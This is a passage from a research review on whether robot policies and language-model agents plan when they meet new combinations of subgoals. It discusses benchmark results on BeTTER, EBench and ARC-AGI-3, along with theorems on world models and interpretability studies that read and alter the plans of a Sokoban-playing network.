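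A shortfall could also mean that the model doesn't see how the subtasks fit together, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge would be a lack of planning ability. They read the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The shortfall in these tasks therefore seems to come mostly from a lack of effort or care within a subtask.

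The same calculation would work for recombination tests with two changes. The experimenter should measure each skill from the states that the sequence produces, and make the prediction for familiar combinations as well as new ones. If an agent falls 20 points short of the prediction on both, the new arrangement isn't the cause. If it matches the prediction on familiar combinations and falls short only on new ones where the usual order leads to a dead end, the likely cause is its choice of order.

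## Do current robot policies and language-model agents recombine subgoals?

The strongest language-model agents recombine familiar subgoals, at least in recent tests. Robot policies trained on demonstrations often fail at new sequences of only two steps. Neither result settles whether these systems plan. The robot tests usually specify the order of the steps, which leaves little to search for, and outsiders don't know what the language models practised in training.

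### Fries without the burger

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which are networks trained on images and text and then trained further to output movements. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines three such models. All three succeed in about 97% to 99% of attempts on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. The paper introduces BeTTER, a benchmark that changes familiar tasks in controlled ways.

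In one task, a simulated robot packs a fast-food order. During training it packs a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. In the test it has to pack the fries and then the drink.

| Policy | Burger, then fries (trained) | Burger, then drink (trained) | Fries, then drink (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 45% | 5% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75% | 40% | 15% |
| Being-H0.5 | 65% | 40% | 0% |

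Every score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials per score. With so few trials, the differences between the policies on the new task could be due to chance, but the drop from the trained sequences is too large for that.

The paper's explanation is habit, or "behavioral inertia". Every training sequence began with the burger, so the sight of all the food makes the robot reach for the burger, whatever the instruction says. Another experiment supports this explanation. Training episodes had always started with two burgers on the table, and the robot packed one first. When the researchers put out only one burger and kept the instruction the same, the policies skipped it and went for the fries. A single remaining burger had become their cue for the fries, which is reactive chaining with the cue in the scene instead of in the instruction.

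However, the new task is a flawed test of recombination because the robot has to start with the fries, and no training episode starts that way. The policy therefore faces both a new order and a first action it has never seen from that scene. An unfamiliar starting state can be enough to make a skill fail, as it was for Zhang and colleagues' robots. The one-burger experiment partly addresses this problem, because it shows that the policies can at least set off towards the fries at the start of an episode. But it doesn't show how often they would have succeeded.

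BeTTER lacks a simple control in which all the food is on the table and the experimenter says only "pack the fries." If the robot still grabbed the burger, its problem could hardly be in combining subgoals, since the instruction contains only one.

Better training data would help too. Three items give six ordered pairs. If training covered every pair except "fries, then drink", the robot would still have seen the fries come first in "fries, then burger" and the drink come second in "burger, then drink". The first item named in the instruction would also vary, which would encourage the robot to attend to it. In BeTTER's training data, that item was always the burger. Wang and colleagues' policy had also learned from lopsided data, and it had reusable skills but couldn't select them under new instructions.

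As a deeper explanation, the paper proposes that turning a vision-language model into a robot policy weakens its representations. The evidence comes from question-answering tests on another model, InternVL-3.5. Shrinking it from 8 billion to 2 billion parameters lowered its score on questions about planning from 40.8% to 33.4%, and on questions about locating things from 27.5% to 6.0%. Further training on images, text and robot data raised the locating score to 29.5% but lowered the planning score slightly, to 32.0%. Limiting the model to one small image, a common way to help robots react quickly, cut the locating score to 7.5% and left the planning score unchanged.

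This may well contribute, but it is indirect evidence about the packing task. The planning score fell by about 9 points in total, while packing success fell by more than 40. A habit learned from the training data could explain the packing result even if the representations were intact.

Other BeTTER tasks show that the policies respond to instructions without properly understanding them. In a coffee-making task, GR00T had learned to reach down for the red object. When the researchers moved that object to the top, GR00T chose correctly in only 5% of trials. Guessing would give 50%, so GR00T was clearly responding to the word "red", but as a signal to move down.

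The researchers saw similar behavior in a real robot. They trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations, half of which involved putting a lemon and then a mangosteen in a basket. When the mangosteen was missing, the robot packed the lemon and then grasped at the empty spot where the mangosteen should have been. It often froze when the lemon was already in the basket, even though only the familiar second step remained.

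None of these tasks requires the robot to compare plans. Packing the fries doesn't affect whether it can pack the drink, and the instruction gives the order. Most of the failures are in skill selection, grounding and tracking progress. They don't show whether the policies could search if a task required it.

### A bookmark and a pen

A language model did much better in a pilot experiment in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot, using camera images to set target positions for the grippers. It was told to place a bookmark and then a pen on an open book, and was given no demonstration. It succeeded in all 10 trials, while π0.5 and OpenWAM-α, two policies trained on the benchmark's demonstrations, succeeded in none.

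The partial scores show where the policies failed. Placing the bookmark first earned 0.5 points, and the policies averaged 0.40 and 0.35, so they must have managed this in eight and seven of the ten trials. After placing the bookmark, they stopped. In the other trials, they handled the pen out of order. The longer instruction doesn't seem to have harmed the first step, since in the benchmark's ordinary bookmark task π0.5 succeeds 55% of the time and OpenWAM-α at most 45%.

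Stopping after the bookmark looks like another failure of skill selection, since the training task presumably ended there. But the policies had never practised putting a pen on a book, so they may also have lacked the skill. In the benchmark's ordinary pen task, π0.5 alone never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra managed only 15% on that task, which suggests that laying a pen on a book is easier. A cleaner test would be to put the bookmark on the book and then the pen in its holder, since the policies had practised both.

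The perfect score also doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra looks ahead, because the order was given and placing the bookmark doesn't interfere with placing the pen. In the benchmark's 26 ordinary tasks, it succeeded in 73.2% of attempts at short tasks but only 27.3% of attempts at long ones. The paper says this was partly because the agent poorly anticipated how the robot's own movements would disturb things. In a task with three detergent bottles, the agent knocked over or dropped a bottle in 19 of 20 episodes.

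It also missed subgoals that the instruction didn't name. When it was told to put every bowl in the dishwasher, it declared success seven times with the door still open, although its one demonstration ended with the door closed. It mentioned a plan to close the door in one of 20 episodes, which was also the only episode it completed.

In a further test, the agent could hand over control to a trained policy at any point. This raised its overall success rate from 46.7% to 53.0% with π0.5 and to 56.0% with a stronger policy, InternW0-Δ. On the dishwasher task, success rose from 5% to 60% and 75%, respectively. But the policy always received the instruction for the whole task, never the agent's current subgoal. The experiment therefore can't show whether these policies would manage new combinations of subgoals if something else chose each next step.

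### Robots with a separate planner

In *HeLM*, a language model keeps a written record of progress and gives a robot policy one command at a time, such as wiping the top of a window. On new variants of five tasks, the robot completed 78.0% of the subtasks on average, compared with 65.7% for a version that remembered past events as images. In longer sequences of button presses, the scores were 95.0% and 63.9%.

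Results were weaker when the steps came in a new order. *HeLM* completed 67.0% of the subtasks when wiping a window, and the image version completed 77.8%. When the task was to move a banana between plates in a new order, *HeLM* completed 61.0% and the image version completed 48.1%.

These scores don't measure recombination well, because they count completed subtasks regardless of order. A robot that ignored the instruction and wiped the window in its old order would score 100%. The paper has a stricter measure, which requires the right order and a proper stop at the end, but reports it only for the ordinary tasks. On those tasks, *HeLM* drops from 85.7% on the lenient measure to 81.3% on the strict one, while the image version drops from 72.9% to 29.3%. The image version's higher score on reordered wiping may therefore include many runs in the wrong order.

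It is also unclear how new the wiping orders were. One part of the paper says training used a single order, but another lists all six possible orders as variants of the ordinary task.

In *TGPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a system that generalises to new combinations of household tasks. A language model turns a vague request, such as cleaning the house for a festival, into a list of subgoals in a formal planning language. A conventional planning program then searches for the actions that achieve each subgoal in turn.

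As with DeepLTL, the design shows where some of the search happens. The program searches only within one subgoal at a time, so it can't compare different orders of subgoals. The language model chooses the order. In training, a list gets no reward if the program can't solve every subgoal on it, so the model can learn to avoid orders that end in a deadlock. It might do this by comparing orders internally or by learning rules about which subgoals should come first, and success on new combinations would be consistent with either.

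### Web tasks and disguised planning problems

Language-model agents used to be poor at combining simple tasks. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced CompWoB, a benchmark of 50 longer tasks made by joining simple web tasks, such as clicking buttons and filling in forms. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded in 94.0% of the simple tasks but only 24.9% of the combined ones. If mistakes were independent, agents with a 94% success rate on each of two tasks would complete both 88% of the time, so an accumulation of ordinary errors can't explain most of the drop. The success rate of models trained on the simple tasks fell less, from 85.4% to 54.8%.

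These scores are now out of date, and even when they were new they gave little evidence about planning, because the instructions listed the steps, much as in BabyAI. Performance also fell when the instructions mentioned the steps in a different order from the one the agent had to follow, which suggests that the agents had trouble reading instructions.

Planning problems with disguised names require the model to do more of the planning itself. Researchers keep the rules of a puzzle such as Blocks World but replace words like "block" and "pick up" with unrelated or meaningless ones. A program that searches using the rules alone would do equally well on both versions. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocks World problems and 52.8% of disguised ones. Earlier language models, which didn't reason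 at length before answering, all scored below 5% on the disguised version.

Newer models narrowed the gap. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a well-known planning program. Disguising the names in the tasks still lowered the scores of all the language models tested, but less than in earlier studies.

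A drop in performance under disguise could mean that a model was partly recalling familiar solutions, or that strange names make the rules harder to keep track of, in which case the model may search well but make more slips. Success under disguise is more informative because it rules out recall triggered by the names, though not recall triggered by the structure. A model that recognises Blocks World behind the new words can still use the habit of unstacking everything and building from the bottom up, which always works unless the test requires short plans.

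### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, makes such habits harder to use. It has 135 games, each with at least six levels, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but nobody explains the rules or the aim. The designers tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set.

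The report says that later levels should require the player to combine ideas from earlier ones. This resembles a recombination test in which the agent has to learn the parts during the test. But *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which studies a preview version with six games, notes that each new level also introduced new mechanics. A player may fail a late level because it hasn't understood the new mechanics, even if it could have combined the old ones. The overall score doesn't distinguish this from a failure to combine them.

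The scoring rewards using few actions. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline number of actions by the agent's number and squares the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, so an agent does best by working things out before it moves. The designers also aimed to exclude levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, although some introductory levels are easier. Some games have an undo button, which makes a wrong turn less serious, but the detour still adds to the action count.

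When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with a provider adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

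GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that this score also depended on the provider adapter. The model scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
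|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the rise happened within the standard setup, so better models account for much of it. Memory accounts for a good part of the rest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes giving the same two aids to an earlier model, GPT-5.6. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with the aids. Its failure in the official setup can't have come simply from an inability to plan.

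GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort are consistent with this. In the standard setup, raising the effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, the corresponding scores were 98.4% and 98.6%. The model may therefore have used some of the extra reasoning in the standard setup to rederive what it had already worked out. But the adapter scores are so close to 100% that extra reasoning could hardly have raised them.

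GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Trial and error or reactive chaining would be hard-pressed to achieve this in unfamiliar games, so it is better evidence of looking ahead than anything in the robot tests. Its strength depends on how unfamiliar the games were.

### Unknown training data

Experimenters know exactly which sequences were in the final training data for BeTTER's policies, but they rarely know this about a commercial language model. Suppose an agent passes 90% of supposedly new combinations, including all those that were actually in its training data. If half of the combinations were in the data, it passes 80% of the truly new ones. If four fifths were, it passes only 50%.

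This can matter even if the agent hasn't seen the exact test. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer can use a model to generate puzzles similar to a benchmark's, check the solutions automatically, and train on millions of them. The foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, perhaps unintentionally. While solving one of their puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours, though its instructions didn't mention the benchmark or the numbering.

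The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. This makes it unlikely that a model has memorised the solutions, but a model could still have practised on many similar games and learned habits that carry over.

Matched pairs of levels, like the corridor with and without an exit, reduce this problem because a general habit such as "nearest first" fails in one of the two. The experimenter should build the levels after the model's training ends and keep them off the internet.

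### Reasoning on the page

Mao and colleagues' limits apply to a network that chooses an action in a single pass through its layers. Current language models often write out their reasoning before they act. They run through their layers again for each token they write, so they can follow much longer chains of consequences. When a model reasons this way, success on a task too deep for one pass shows little about what the network can do in one pass.

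A language-model agent can also search in its written notes. It might list two routes, predict that the first uses up the only key, and choose the second. If the notes determine what the agent does, this is internal search in the sense used here, because the notes are part of the agent. An observer can then read the search instead of inferring it from a score.

ARC Prize found something close to this in GPT-6 Astra's notes. The model wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games and invented a shorthand to track the state of play and plan its actions. So it had a written world model, which search requires, but a model can also use such notes just to remember where things are. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the ability impressive but points out that outsiders don't know how robust it is or how the system works.

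The highest scores are the hardest to interpret in this way, because the provider adapter preserves reasoning that outsiders can't read. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that a model may use its own tools behind the company's interface. If one of those tools tried out sequences of moves, the system as a whole would be searching, but the network itself might not be.

Even readable reasoning may not drive an agent's choice. The navigation model in *VLAN* could name an obstacle correctly without moving accordingly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should take more measurements but didn't take them. An experimenter can test whether the reasoning affects the choice by editing the agent's notes. Suppose an agent has written that a key breaks after one use and has planned its route around this. The experimenter changes the note to say that the key is reusable, deletes the planned route and lets the agent continue.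 If the agent now wastes the key on the nearest door, its choice depended on the note. If it still saves the key, the information must also be stored somewhere else, perhaps in an earlier part of the conversation or inside the network.

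## What is inside agents that solve new combinations?

An agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks must contain a world model, in the sense that its choices reveal how its world works. This follows from a theorem, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent searches. To find out, researchers have to look inside the agent. They have done this most thoroughly with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network works out routes for the boxes before it moves them and drops routes that run into walls.

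### What an agent's choices reveal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that sees its whole surroundings and pursues goals made of subgoals. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals the agent must complete in sequence, so "get the key, then open the door" has depth 2. A composite goal lets the agent choose between sequences, and its depth is that of the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot could meet its goal either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

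The agent may fall short of the best possible agent by up to a fraction δ, called its failure rate. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. It must meet this standard on every composite goal up to some depth *n*.

Let *P* be the probability that a particular action in a particular situation leads to a particular outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that, if *n* is greater than 1, an observer can calculate an estimate of *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

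$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error is zero if the outcome is certain or impossible, and can be largest when the outcome has a probability of 0.5. In that case, an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0 gives an error of at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 501.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose pressing a lever releases a ball with probability 0.7. The agent must press it ten times and can aim for either "at most *r* balls" or "more than *r* balls". Its first action shows its choice, say left for the first goal and right for the second. With *r* = 6, the chances are 35% and 65%, so a good agent goes right. With *r* = 7, they are 62% and 38%, so it goes left. An experimenter who raises *r* from 0 and sees the agent switch at 7 can conclude that the probability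 is about 0.7. More presses give a more precise estimate, but they also make the goal deeper. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which adds to the error.

The argument fails if all the agent's goals concern only the next outcome. To get a ball immediately, an agent with two levers only has to know which is more likely to release one. It picks the same lever whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind put no useful limits on *P*.

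They also tried their method on agents in a small random world with 20 situations and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

### A world model without search

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't show what an agent uses its world model for. The lever agent could be following a stored table with 11 entries, "right" for *r* from 0 to 6 and "left" from 7 to 10. An observer could work out the probability from this table, although the agent never predicts anything.

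The proof uses only a small set of composite goals, so the success it relies on could come from a table of stored answers, even if no agent could store an answer for every composite goal. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, calculates that the number of composite goals grows doubly exponentially with depth.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. Strangely, the second extension implies that a good agent must know the odds of each outcome even if every situation looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals in the proof require almost no skill at navigating. They have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the lever as often as it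 needs to, and its only real decision is which bet to take at the start. Cifuentes notes that this extension might be false if there were a penalty for taking too long, and that it fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true situation.

Judging odds in this way is very different from arranging subgoals that interfere with one another. Both papers also assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other. This rules out dead ends, such as using a single-use key on the wrong door, which are some of the best tests of looking ahead.

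The term "world model" also has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among what researchers call world models. Richens and colleagues require a world model to predict the results of actions, so tracking where objects are isn't enough.

An agent that fails on new combinations may still have a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss what an agent knows about its world if the agent plans badly. Examining the agent's internal activity might still reveal that knowledge.

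### The Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the agent has to push boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. It cannot pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and a badly placed box can block the way for another. The subgoals therefore interact, often irreversibly.

Guez and colleagues trained a network on levels with four boxes. The network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Its memory carries over from one move to the next and has the same layout as the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square. The network learned by trial and error, without the rules of the game or a search procedure built in.

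After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for an ordinary deep network and 56% for one whose structure is modeled on a planning algorithm. When Guez and colleagues added boxes without enlarging the grid, the first network's performance fell by only 3.5% with seven boxes. This is a recombination test of sorts, since each box is a familiar subgoal and only the number of boxes is new.

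The network also solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues made it stand still at the start, which gave it extra time to compute before moving. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a copy of the network and measured a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps.

Extra computation can help an agent in ways unrelated to search, but execution is easy in Sokoban because the agent sees the whole board and has only four moves. The network's mistakes also suggest that it used the extra computation to choose better. Without it, the network failed some levels that it could otherwise solve, and in those levels it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

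### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues suspected that complicated habits might produce all this behaviour, so they trained a similar network and examined its memory. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes had to answer two questions:

- Will the agent step onto this square later, and if so, from which direction next time?
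- Will the agent push a box off this square later, and if so, in which direction next time?

The right answers for the probes can't be known until the level is over. The probes were given only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square in question, but they did far better than similar probes given the board itself. The network had therefore computed much of the answer already, and the probes were not doing the planning.

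When the answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these paths develop while the network ran through its layers. Several parts grew at a time, some forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. In one level, a short but impossible route appeared first, and then a longer, possible one replaced it. In another, the network changed which target a box was heading for. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted what it would later do steadily better.

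A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. They then changed the network's memory so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and a square at the start of the long route pointed along it. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made equally large changes in random directions.

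| Route altered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28% to 34% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4% to 32% |

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the plan also changed to fit the new route. This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, two of the three things they require of a planner. The third is that it evaluates plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence for this is weaker, consisting mainly of individual levels in which the network replaced a poor plan with a better one.

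### Fifty steps ahead, and walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2024 with harder levels. Their probe identified at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. When they altered the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the new direction in 49.3% of cases on average. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three other directions worked without obviously trapping the box. The network tended to resist changes that would have left a box stuck against a wall. When they gave it a poor plan and then stopped interfering, it usually made a better one and followed that.

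They also explained an odd habit. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs it a little reward. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it does this to gain time to plan, and they have several kinds of evidence:

- Most circles begin within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still poor.
- The plan improves faster during circles than at comparable moments in other levels, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60 on a measure of accuracy.
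- Six forced thinking steps at the start remove about 75% of the early circles.
- When they replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of levels.

Some circles may still be accidents, but together these results make the explanation convincing. They also matter for recombination tests that score the number of steps, because an agent that wanders at first might seem to have no plan when it is still making one.

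The network's final layers accept only a 10 × 10 board, including the outer walls. To test it on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a simple readout of the next move. On a collection of levels made by other people, this version solved 221 of the 486 that fit within the original board size, but only 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels.

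The failures are hard to interpret, because the readout matched the original network's choices only 77.9% of the time on familiar medium-difficulty levels. A simpler test, using a long zigzag corridor with no difficult choices, showed a clear limit. The network succeeded on boards up to 15 × 15 and failed on anything larger, however long it had to compute.

### How a route grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. They found that 59 of these channels contain parts of the plan and can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the agent intends to push a box right from that square.

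Erasing what these 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random, still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't mainly due to there being more plan channels.

Some channels represent moves in roughly the next ten steps, and others represent later moves. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, then transfers it to the short-term channel.

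Routes grow through the network's kernels, small grids of learned weights that determine how activity on one square affects its neighbours. The process works as follows:

1. The network marks possible first pushes next to the boxes and possible last pushes next to the targets.
2. Kernels extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Those for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it.
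3. Walls produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path and erase it, which lets another path grow from an earlier junction.
4. Where short-term paths in different directions compete for a square, each suppresses the others and the strongest wins.

The kernels in the second step contain part of a world model, because they encode where a push will move a box. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step on a 20 × 20 level where the first path ran into a wall. When they changed the negative numbers near the wall to positive ones, the network stopped backtracking and planned a route through the wall. To test the fourth step, they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, and the network then kept both routes in its plan.

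The network fails on larger boards partly because activity fades as a path gets longer, so a path that is too long never reaches its target. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the misleading path. A larger increase could make the network go round in loops. The original network therefore failed in the zigzag corridor because it couldn't extend its plan far enough, although it already had a working way to make one.

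### Does this count as search?

When planning a route for a single box, the network fits the definition of internal search fairly well. It generates paths, predicts where pushes lead, rejects paths that hit walls, and chooses among the rest. This goes further than methods that only pass value back from the goal, because the routes compete directly.

This search is crude, though, because the network compares paths square by square, and the strength of a path doesn't measure how good the whole plan is. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with two half-finished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when each had two squares left to complete, but chose the shorter one when the longer had three left and the shorter had two. It normally finds short routes because they join up sooner.

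The two groups of results support different conclusions. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. They couldn't find a value for each plan in its memory, and the thinking time it needed on a level didn't match how much work A\*, a standard search program, did. The 2025 paper concludes that the network is an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, and treats the strengths of the paths as a learned value function. The local competition between paths may explain why nobody found a separate value for each plan. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether path strengths that don't depend on length qualify.

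For recombination, the order of the boxes matters more than the route of any one box, but how the network determines that order is mostly unknown. It takes order into account to some extent, since extra thinking time stops it from placing the first box too soon. It also sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first to save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't yet explain how or when it switches between boxes. The network could be comparing orders or following learned rules about which box to move first.

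It is also unclear how general the mechanism is. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main parts in four more networks of the same design. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in an ordinary deep network without memory, and in a similar network that plays simplified Pac-Man. These are all small networks in grid worlds, and a memory laid out like the board makes it easy to store a plan as a path. A robot policy or language model may represent a subgoal such as "holding the key" differently, and probes for paths could miss it.

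### Altering a plan during a recombination test

None of these Sokoban studies held out a combination of subgoals from training and then altered the agent's plan while it faced that combination. In the two that came closest, Bush and colleagues altered plans in levels their agent couldn't normally solve, to push it towards the solution, and Taufeeque and colleagues changed the numbers at the wall on a board much larger than those in training. But both groups trained their networks on random levels, which may have included similar arrangements of subgoals.

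The combined experiment could use coloured boxes with matching targets, since ordinary Sokoban boxes are interchangeable. In some levels, the blue box on its target would block the red box's only route, so red would have to go first. In others, blue would have to go first. During training, red and blue would appear together only in levels where blue goes first, but each would also appear with green and yellow boxes in both orders. The agent would learn that boxes can block each other, but it could also learn to always move blue before red. The test would use levels where red has to go first, so that habit would always fail.

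If the agent solves the test levels, the experimenter can look for the cause in four steps:

1. Read the plan before the first push, using probes trained only on familiar levels.
2. Remove the red box's route from the plan. If the plan guides the agent, it should now move blue first and get stuck.
3. Restore the route, and suppress whatever tells the network that the blue box will be in the way. If the agent put red first because it foresaw the blockage, it should return to its habit.
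4. Make equally large changes to parts of the memory that have nothing to do with the conflict.

Suppose the agent normally solves 90% of the test levels. If it solves 25% when the experimenter hides the blockage and 88% after an irrelevant change, its choice of order must depend on the predicted blockage. But a learned rule such as "if blue's target is on red's route, move red first" would give the same result. To distinguish such a rule from search, the experimenter would need to check whether the network first forms a plan to move blue first, then drops it when the routes collide.

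The third step may be difficult. The network marks existing walls with negative numbers, but nobody has shown that it also marks the future positions of boxes. Existing probes are also better at finding the routes boxes will take than the order in which the agent will move them. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe that predicted fairly accurately which box the agent would move next, but altering the network's memory to indicate a different box changed the agent's behaviour in only 5.5% of cases on average.

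The same method would help explain a failure. If the plan puts red first but the agent still gets stuck, the problem lies in carrying out the plan. If the plan puts blue first, the experimenter can overwrite it with the correct order. If the agent then solves the level, it had the skills it needed and lacked only the right plan.
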